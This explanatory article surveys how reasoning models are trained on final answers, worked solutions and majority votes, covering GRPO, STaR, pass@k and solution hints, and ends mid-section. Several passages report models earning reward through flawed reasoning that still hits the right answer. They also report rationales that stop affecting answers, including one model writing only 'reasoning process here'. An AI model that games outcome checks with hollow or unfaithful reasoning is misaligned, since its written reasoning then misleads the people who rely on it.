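# Final answers, reference solutions and majority votes as supervision for training reasoning

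## What kinds of supervision can a reasoning model be trained on?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further on problems, most often in mathematics or programming. This training needs supervision, which is information about which outputs should become more likely. The supervision can be a short correct answer, a worked solution, or the answer the model itself produces most often, which requires no outside information. Only some of the problems people would like to train on have answers that a computer can check, so it matters whether worked solutions can take their place. Most of the controlled comparisons use mathematics and open models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial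 systems.

The written reasoning that leads to an answer is a rationale, or a chain of thought when a model writes it. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a response as a rationale *c*, which the model produces from the problem *x*, followed by an answer *a*, which it produces from *x* and *c*. A correct rationale that comes with the data is a reference solution, or gold rationale. A short correct answer that a program can compare with the model's is a final-answer label. Papers use these terms differently. For instance, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses "reference solution" for the answer its checker matches against, although the method needs no worked steps.

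### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. The model receives a problem *x* and a target text *y*, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make each token of *y* (a word or piece of a word) more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. For one example, the loss in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

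where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The pressure is therefore greatest where the reference text departs from what the model would have written. An unfamiliar turn of phrase counts in the same way as a missing idea.

Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model samples several attempts at a problem, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. Each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where a program computes the reward by checking the outcome. The program replaces a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human preferences.

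In a self-improvement loop, a model is trained repeatedly on its own samples. It writes solutions, a signal selects or scores them, and the model trained on them writes the next batch. STaR (2022), an early example, fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reach the known answer. In some loops, outside data is used only at the selection step. In one stage of *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the model shortens its own solutions, and the verified solution is used only to decide which rewrites to keep.

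### The GRPO advantage

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common algorithm for RLVR. It samples a group of G attempts at the same problem, gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes for each attempt an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 (dividing the summed squares by the group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does), so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts are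 correct; if only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the original example +0.75 and −0.25.

Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage. Clipping limits how far a single update can move the model, and a penalty keeps the model close to a fixed reference copy. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a muddled step in a correct attempt is rewarded along with the sound ones.

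DeepSeek-AI trained a very large model this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sampling 16 attempts per question. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program checked it. A second reward covered the format. The company skipped SFT before this stage because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

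*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the formula gives each one an advantage of zero, leaving only the penalty term to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight will be all wrong, so even a correct answer label may teach it almost nothing. A worked solution might help here, since it contains text that the model has failed to produce.

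Imitation and reward are similar enough that *DeepSeekMath* describes both with one formula, in which every method multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1. Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses the model's own samples, with a coefficient of 1 for correct ones and 0 for the rest. GRPO also uses the model's own samples, but its coefficient can be negative, so wrong attempts become less likely.

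### One problem, four kinds of data

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In the example in OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold in all. The stored solution has two steps, 48/2 = 24 for May and 48 + 24 = 72 altogether. A last line then holds only a marker and the number 72. The same problem can reach a training run in four forms:

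| Form of the data | What comes with the question | What training can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 72 | Reward attempts that end in 72 |
| Full solution | Both steps and the last line | Imitate the steps, reward the answer, or both |
| Solution without its last line | Both steps | Imitate the steps, or compare attempts with them |
| Question alone | Nothing | Reward attempts that agree with the model's most common answer |

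Removing the last line doesn't hide the answer, because 72 also appears at the end of the second step. A program that looks for the marker finds nothing, but a model that imitates the text still learns to write the answer. To withhold the number, an experimenter must also cut the second step, which removes half the reasoning.

Suppose that the training data contains only the question, and the model makes eight attempts. (The votes here are invented, and current models rarely miss a problem this easy.) Two attempts reach the correct answer, 72. Three stop at 24, the figure for May. Two double instead of halving and get 144, and one assumes equal sales in both months and gets 96. The majority-vote label is then 24, although three of eight is not strictly a majority. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) states that the largest group wins, whether or not it exceeds half. With 24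 as the label, GRPO gives each of the three attempts that answered 24 an advantage of +1.29, and each of the two correct attempts −0.77. With the true label, the correct attempts would each have received +1.73, so changing the label alone reverses the direction of their update.

### pass@k and maj@k

The same eight attempts show how researchers measure what a model can do. For a single problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and maj@k is the probability that the most common answer among *k* attempts is correct. Averaged over a test set, each becomes a percentage. With *n* saved attempts of which *c* are correct, the usual estimate is

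$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Natalia's problem has *n* = 8 and *c* = 2. So pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 1 − 15/28 = 0.46, pass@4 is 0.79 and pass@8 is 1. The vote goes the other way: maj@1 is also 0.25, but maj@8 is 0, because 24 has three votes and 72 has two. (At *k* = 2, breaking ties at random, maj@2 is still 0.25.)

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@k and maj@k as potential that voting leaves unused, because a correct answer is sometimes among the samples but loses the vote. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) found a considerable gap in their own mathematics models and trained a model to choose among candidate solutions in order to narrow it. Training can also change one measure without the other. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model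 raised maj@k on two mathematics benchmarks but not pass@k, so the model gave correct answers more consistently but did not solve more of the problems when it had many tries.

### A gold rationale without a final answer

This phrase can mean three different things, and results for one of them need not carry over to the others.

A model can be given a reference solution with the answer removed. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) shows a model the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution and withholds the rest, which typically contains the answer. With this help, the model solved problems it never solved under ordinary sampling, amounting to a further 5.85% of an olympiad collection. The procedure still uses the known answer to select correct solutions, and trains only on those.

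Other problems have no short answer because they ask for a proof. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) assembled 709 such problems from doctoral qualifying examinations at four American universities, each with a human-written proof. The median proof is 118 words long. Tang and colleagues also use a set of proofs because proofs lack short answers. They call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer.

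In the last case, an answer exists, or could exist, but nobody has put it into a form that a program can check. Moshkov and colleagues collected 540,000 problems from an online mathematics forum. Their pipeline extracted a final answer from the discussion for 190,000 of them and found none for 90,000. The other 260,000 began as proof questions, which a language model rewrote as questions with an answer. For the rewritten questions and those with no extracted answer, the team treated the most common answer among two strong models' candidate solutions as correct. Nearly two thirds of the dataset therefore relies on a vote. The rewriting also shows that proof questions can be converted into questions with an answer, although a model that finds the right value has not necessarily learned to prove anything.

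These differences affect whether gold rationales can replace answer labels. Deleting known answers allows a clean test, because a model can also be trained on the same problems with their labels to measure how much the labels help. But the solutions in such a test still lead to a single number. Success is therefore encouraging evidence that the approach would work on forum solutions whose answers haven't been extracted, but much weaker evidence that it would work on proofs.

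### Why "weaker" is not a single scale

A full solution contains more information than a final answer, but a final answer is easier to check new attempts against. The written solution to Natalia's problem includes the answer, 72, but it can't be recovered from that number alone. An attempt that computes 48 × 1.5 = 72 is correct but shares hardly any steps with the reference solution. A program that compares final answers accepts this attempt at once, while comparing it with the written solution takes some judgement about whether the two arguments are equivalent. However, the program also accepts a wrong argument that happens to end in 72.

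Final answers are easy to check only when they are simple. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that common checking programs can fail to recognise (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) and (a+c)(c+b)(b+a) as the same expression, and so mark correct attempts wrong. Its developers kept only problems with integer answers and, after further cleaning, had 42,000 of more than 100,000 candidates left. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reduced roughly 20,000 problems to 4,325 after dropping those that asked for proofs, had answers without a stable format, or were solved too often by a strong model. Tang and colleagues estimated that at least 40% of the training examples in a mathematics collection they used could not be verified by their automatic scorer.

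Supervision that carries more information does not always cost more to obtain. Majority votes need only computing time, while good rationales need skilled people. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which trains models to infer formulas from pictures of physical fields, has such rationales for only 1,500 of its 15,000 examples. When the researchers had models imitate them for further examples, the results contained invented cues and logical gaps that were hard to filter out. Human solutions can also contain errors, and people often check them by their final answers. For GSM8K, contractors re-solved one another's problems and compared final answers. After repairs, a second round on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of the problems. This procedure would miss a faulty step that led to the right number.

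Solutions that already exist in textbooks, forums and competition archives are easy to collect, but RLVR often leaves them unused. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on a well-known mathematics dataset in which every record includes a reference solution, but uses only the problems and final answers. Problems that no program can check may also be worth keeping. When *OpenThoughts* (2025) removed proof questions from a training set for imitation, results fell by 5.6 points on average, though some of that loss may reflect the smaller dataset.

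## How does a known final answer drive self-improvement?

A program can use a known final answer to pick out a model's successful attempts without anyone reading them, and the model can then train on those attempts. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to improve a language model's reasoning over several rounds, starting from only about ten worked examples. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is much weaker than current models of that size, so its scores are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

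### The STaR loop

The training data consists of problems and their correct answers. One round goes as follows:

1. The researchers put about ten solved examples, each with a rationale, in front of every training problem. This is few-shot prompting, and it leads the model to write a rationale of its own before it answers.
2. The model makes one attempt at each problem, always choosing the most probable next token.
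3. A program compares the answers with the labels and keeps only the attempts that match.
4. The model tries again at every problem it got wrong, this time with the correct answer marked in the prompt. The program keeps the new rationale if it ends in that answer. The researchers call this step rationalization.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-J on both sets of rationales. They leave the marked answer out of the prompt, so the training text looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

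The fine-tuned model makes the attempts for the next round, and the process repeats until accuracy levels off. To limit overfitting, each round fine-tunes the original GPT-J rather than the latest version.

Without rationalization, a problem that the model fails adds nothing to the training data, and progress ends once the model stops solving new problems. Rationalization gives the model the correct answer and has it work backwards to a rationale, which is easier than solving the problem unaided. In one example from the prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be a place where groceries sit before checkout, and the cart fits best.

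Zelikman and colleagues first tested the loop on adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the carrying written out. With few-shot prompting alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds it reached 89.5% accuracy over all lengths, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no working. Rationalization made learning faster here. One round with it raised two-digit accuracy to 32%, and the model learned several lengths at once. Without it, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

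The other two tests used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| How GPT-J was prepared | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning to give the answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
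| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Direct fine-tuning and STaR start from the same labels, but direct fine-tuning used more of them. It trained on every problem, while STaR without rationalization ended up with usable rationales for 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA problems and 25.0% of those in GSM8K. So the labels helped more as a filter on the model's own reasoning than as text to predict. On CommonsenseQA, the full method came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger.

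Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K, and the GSM8K run with rationalization also had ten extra rounds. It contributed rationales for only 0.5% of the GSM8K problems. GPT-J evidently struggled to write rationales for many of these problems even when given the answer.

The loop also needs a model that can already reason a little. It failed to start with the older and smaller GPT-2, even on addition.

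### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

Suppose that a model with parameters θ reads problem *x*, then writes a rationale *r* and an answer *ŷ*, and that the label is *y*. The number of training problems it can expect to get right is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,\hat y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat y = y_i)\big],$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. To raise J, training needs its gradient, the direction in which to change θ. The gradient of a probability π equals π times the gradient of log π, which gives

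$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat y = y_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(r,\hat y\mid x_i)\big].$$

This is a policy gradient, which is standard in this kind of reinforcement learning. The last factor is the direction in which SFT would move the model if the attempt were its target text. The indicator is zero for every failed attempt, so only successful attempts contribute. Fine-tuning on the successful attempts therefore moves the model approximately towards higher expected accuracy.

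Zelikman and colleagues note that STaR approximates the formula in two ways. It uses the model's most probable attempt instead of random samples, and it takes many training steps on one batch of attempts, although the model changes after the first step. Rationalization departs further from the formula because the model sees the answer when it writes those rationales, and it might hardly ever produce them from the question alone.

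GRPO stays closer to the formula, because its attempts are random samples and it takes fresh ones as the model changes. It also subtracts the group's average reward. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible attempts sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] = \sum \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\sum\pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

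The group average isn't quite a constant, since it includes the attempt itself, so subtracting it shrinks the expected gradient to 7/8 of its size for a group of eight. Apart from this scaling, the subtraction changes the noise in the gradient and the treatment of failures, which STaR's filter ignores.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. In a large group, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time. A success on the harder problem therefore counts about five times as much, relative to a success on the easier one, as it would if training maximized accuracy.

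### Right answers from bad reasoning

These formulas use the label only to check the final answer, so a faulty rationale that reaches the correct answer gets the same credit as a sound one.

Flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer more often when the answer is easy to guess. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a guess succeeds about 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the STaR rationales behind correct answers on this dataset only restated what the question asked for and asserted that the chosen option had that property. When they drew more varied samples instead of using rationalization, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became more common, and the resulting models were consistently worse. On addition, the written working eventually became meaningless. Bad reasoning would be even harder to filter out on questions with only two possible answers, and the researchers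 left that problem open.

Some evidence suggests that the rationales improved anyway. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the later ones higher. They also preferred the later rationales to ones written by people, which the researchers took as a sign that good ones are hard to collect. But the rankings were opinions about which rationale best justified an answer, and the test didn't check each step for errors.

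Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, did check the steps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K in two main ways. The outcome-based version was essentially STaR without rationalization. The model was given five worked examples in the prompt, made 96 attempts at each problem, and was fine-tuned on the attempts that reached the right answer. The process-based version was trained to imitate the human solutions that come with GSM8K. At test time, each model generated 96 attempts per problem and gave the most common answer.

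The outcome-based model gave wrong final answers on 23.5% of problems, almost the same as the 22.3% for the model that imitated human solutions. When each model gave only its most probable attempt, the outcome-based model made fewer errors (36.4% against 41.1%). It needed labels of only one to four tokens per problem, while the human solutions contain hundreds.

The researchers took 200 correctly answered problems per model and asked people to mark the first major mistake in the reasoning, if any. They found a mistake in 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the other model's. One flawed solution is for a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly works out six masks a day, then writes that there are two days in a day, and multiplies by two to get 12. The answer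 is right, so the filter would keep this solution for training.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters found one, the figures are 7.9% for the outcome-based model and 4.8% for the other; if one rater is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

Uesato and colleagues also found that a model can learn indirectly about the quality of reasoning steps from answer labels. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step of an attempt, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. When they used this reward model instead of the answer check to choose attempts for training, the share of correct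 answers with faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. A reward model also picked the final answer in both of these tests. They warn that this effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

### Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

A rationale can be free of errors and still have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this before and after RLVR. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the rationale off early and makes the model answer at once. If *p_k* is the probability of the model's original answer after the first *k* tokens of a rationale, and *T* is its full length, then

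$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A Bernoulli distribution describes an event that either happens or doesn't. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout the rationale, CIR is 0 because the rationale hasn't changed that probability.

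The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could follow the rationale. The researchers delete the answer from the rationale and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times. A rationale can pass this test with some steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

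Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, ended up giving "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions, as its rationale for one type of number puzzle.

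One explanation is that these tasks didn't require written reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models without reasoning were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models with reasoning were 18 points more accurate. The outcome reward seems to keep the reasoning meaningful on tasks where the model needs it to get the answer, and to let it deteriorate on other tasks.

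This fits the result on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, too, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The decline was found in small models on mostly non-mathematical puzzles, so it may not occur in every RLVR run in mathematics.

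Fine-tuning on a few good rationales before RLVR was enough to prevent the decline. For eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers collected rationales from a stronger model, o3-mini, fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning text without the final-answer field, and then ran RLVR as before. With 64 rationales, CIR ended at around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at around 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy had levelled off at about 30% without the rationales and went clearly higher with the larger sets. Here the rationales added something that the labels had not supplied, though the RLVR stage still depended on the labels. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved both measures, at about the same accuracy, and required no outside rationales.

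### When every attempt fails

On a problem that the model never solves, STaR's filter keeps nothing and GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, put this as a condition on the whole group. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

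$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

For a group of *G* = 8 attempts, the chance *u* of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 99% when the model solves the problem half the time, 57% when it solves it one time in ten, and 0.8% when it solves it one time in a thousand. When the success rate *p* is small, *u* is roughly *Gp*, so halving the success rate roughly halves the number of useful groups. Problems that are too easy also produce few useful groups, because *u* is symmetric around *p* = 1/2.

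Problems that a model never solves are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training set, and it failed all 32 attempts at more than half of the problems. They then tested ways to improve the model on a set of hard problems it had failed 128 times in a row. Rewarding more random behaviour, allowing larger updates after rare successes and rewarding pass@k directly all failed to help, and the first two also made the model's output increasingly random.

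Adding easier problems made the model worse at hard ones. After RLVR on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved 13.6% of them on a single attempt. It solved 8.2% when 256 easier problems were mixed in, and 2.2% when a thousand were. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards, at the expense of everything else.

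The 13.6% also shows that "unsolvable" is too strong a word for these problems. In a fresh test before training, the model got 0.57% of attempts right, even though the researchers had selected problems with no successes in earlier attempts. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has about an even chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. Plain RLVR can eventually find such a success and learn from it, but slowly.

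### Starting the model partway through a solution

If a reference solution exists, including part of it in the prompt can make success more likely during training. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, illustrate this with a two-part solution. If the model gets each part right one time in a hundred, it needs around 10,000 attempts to find the whole solution, but only around 100 when the prompt includes the first part. The model completes the solution, and the reward still depends on a program's check of the final answer. The model gets no hint at test time.

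*POPE* helps a model with hard problems by showing it the opening of a human-written solution. For each problem, the researchers try openings of several lengths and choose the shortest one with which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, they take a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They instruct the model to study the partial solution and continue from it. Half of the hard problems in the training mixture include the opening. The model trains only on its own continuations, not on predicting the human text.

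The table gives the results in percent. The hard set contains the training problems, so its columns measure how much the model learned from them. HMMT 2025, a set of problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, tests whether that learning carries over to new problems.

| Training problems | Solution openings | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
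| Hard only | No | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard only | Yes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easier | No | 8.2 | 23.8 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easier | Yes | 14.3 | 38.9 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | No | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | Yes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

The openings helped most where easier problems had crowded out the hard ones. On new problems, the gains were smaller and less consistent. With a thousand easier problems in the mixture, the openings made almost no difference on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) (62.0% against 61.9%).

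Practice with a solution's opening also helps the model on problems without one, even though the model never learns to write the opening. Qu and colleagues propose that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a guided attempt also works through steps near the start of the problem. They tested this by telling the model to use the opening without restating or revisiting it. The model then did better on problems that came with an opening and worse on the same problems without one, as expected if their explanation is right.

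*QuestA* starts with longer hints, taken from solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. They contain the first 50% of the solution for the first 100 training steps and the first 25% for the next 1,900. The researchers began with about 26,000 difficult problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 50% hint, the number of problems that the model solved in all eight attempts rose from 6,391 to 17,741. Such problems are as useless for GRPO training as ones the model never solves, so the researchers kept only problems that the model solved at most four times out of eight with the hint.

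Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. A control run on the same problems without the hints reached 60.4%, so the hints account for only 2.8 points of the gain. They also sped up training, since the hinted run passed the control's final score in a little over half as many steps.

The whole advantage of the hints seems to have depended on the switch from 50% to 25%. A run that kept the 50% hints throughout scored 60.3%, no better than the run without hints. This is a little puzzling, because the shorter hints barely made the problems easier. They reduced the number of problems that the model failed eight times out of eight only from 3,812 to 3,155. Plausibly, long hints get training started, and the model must then practise under conditions close to those of the test.

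The opening of a solution is also a crude hint. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) argues that the opening may be routine, while the insight the model lacks comes later. Liao and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model read the reference solution and write a short plan that describes only the procedure. The model receives a plan only when all its attempts at a problem have failed, and a more detailed one if it fails again. As the model improves, it rewrites the plans to suit its current ability. For three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, average gains over GRPO on six benchmarks were 1.2 to 2.0 points.

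They also insist on keeping the plan in the prompt when the update is computed. If the model writes a solution with the plan in view but training treats it as a response to the problem alone, the solution does not come from the distribution that the update assumes, and training becomes less stable. STaR's rationalization creates the same mismatch when it deletes the marked answer, but it imitates only successful attempts and so avoids the negative updates of GRPO.

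The solution can also stay out of the prompt. Some methods show it only to a teacher copy of the model. Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance*, leave GRPO's attempts unchanged and add a separate update for problems where all of them fail. This update trains the model to imitate the reference solution, giving some tokens more weight than others. The model first extracts a plan from the solution. The researchers then compute each solution token's probability without the plan and with it, and weight the token by the square root of the product. A token whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.80 gets a weight of 0.20, four times its original probability. One that stays at 0.90 gets a weight of 0.90. The weighting is meant to strengthen the steps that depend on knowing the plan and leave routine algebra alone. Compared with GRPO, average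 accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 2.4 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1.0 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

All these methods still need final-answer labels, since training uses them to determine which attempts to reward. Using a reference solution makes attempts succeed more often, and the gains over comparable training without one are mostly a few points. How training uses the solution can matter more than whether it has one. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model to imitate the full human solutions, it solved only 2.0% of the hard problems on a single attempt, compared with 13.6% after RLVR without solutions. The fine-tuning also lowered its AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%.

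## What does a model learn by imitating reference solutions?

SFT on reference solutions raises the probability of every token in each solution, which is assumed to be correct. It doesn't involve grading the model's attempts, so it needs no answer check and can use proofs as well as solutions that end in a number. Even when a solution ends in a number, that number makes up little of the loss. In a 300-token solution to a word problem, the final answer might account for three of the 300 terms.

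SFT pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, whether they reflect a missing idea or only unfamiliar wording. If the model gives a reference token probability *p*, the push on the token's raw score (its value before conversion to a probability) is 1 − *p*, or 0.99 for a token at 0.01. Duc and colleagues build on dynamic fine-tuning, a variant that multiplies each token's loss by *p* and so reduces the push to *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.01 for the same token. This keeps unfamiliar wording from dominating the update, but the model also learns very little from steps it would almost never have written.

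Another problem is that during SFT the model predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, but at test time it has to continue from its own. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and use. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, and at each step the model has a 2% chance of writing something unlike anything in the references. About 64% of its solutions would contain at least one such step. Finished solutions rarely include mistakes and their corrections, so SFT gives the model little practice in recovering. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, including those in which it made a mistake and recovered.

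### Why human solutions can make a model worse

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, attribute part of the problem to what experts leave out. One geometry solution in their data relies on an angle being acute without showing why, and others state the result of the quadratic formula without the calculation. A human reader fills these gaps, but a model that learns to skip steps jumps to a result without writing the steps it needs to compute it. Experts also leave out their dead ends, so the solutions contain no examples of noticing an error and backtracking.

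In several experiments, SFT on worked solutions left a model worse than it was before. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 738 very hard problems. SFT on the reference solutions lowered scores on most of the five mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO left scores unchanged because no attempt succeeded.

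*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. After SFT on short solutions from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems, the model's accuracy on 500 problems from MATH fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. SFT on 4,618 long solutions by the reasoning model QwQ instead raised it to 89.2%.

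In one printed example of the short style, the problem asks for how many integers *n* a certain square root is real. The solution derives that *n* must be above 1,000 and also at most 100, identifies the contradiction, then drops the first condition and answers 100 instead of the correct 901. It doesn't go back to find the faulty step, which a longer solution would have room to do.

The models in these experiments had already been trained further on instructions or reasoning, and imitation can partly undo that training. Imitation worked better in the GSM8K experiments by Uesato and colleagues, but their model had no such training to undo, and solutions to grade-school problems have fewer steps to skip.

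Asking people to write fuller solutions may not be enough. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), volunteers with competition experience wrote solutions to 50 problems, and the researchers refined these into four versions of increasing detail and structure. Even solutions of about 3,000 tokens, much longer than those in textbooks, were less effective for training than the output of reasoning models. The researchers give two reasons. People usually solve a problem informally before writing it up, so the written solution leaves out their search. Their styles also vary, which makes it hard for a model to find a common pattern in so few examples.

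### Human solutions against the model's own

If unfamiliar text is the problem, a model should learn more from solutions it wrote itself. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Human Data* with PaLM 2, a long-outdated Google model. Their method, ReST-EM, is close to STaR without rationalization, except that the model writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem and trains on up to ten correct ones.

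To compare human and model-written solutions fairly, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 problems that the model had solved at least once. They trained one copy of the model on a single human solution per problem, and another on a single correct solution of the model's own, picked at random. The second copy did better on the test problems. A smaller version of PaLM 2 also learned more from the larger version's solutions than from human ones, so model-written solutions can work better even when a different model wrote them. Singh and colleagues suspect that solutions by models help more because they are closer to what a model would write.

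This result favours final-answer labels over gold rationales, but only on problems that the model can already solve.

### Rewriting expert solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to rewrite someone else's solution in its own way. Mendes and colleagues use this ability in a method called distribution aligned imitation learning (DAIL). The model reads an expert solution and writes a longer one, filling in the skipped steps as if it were working without help.

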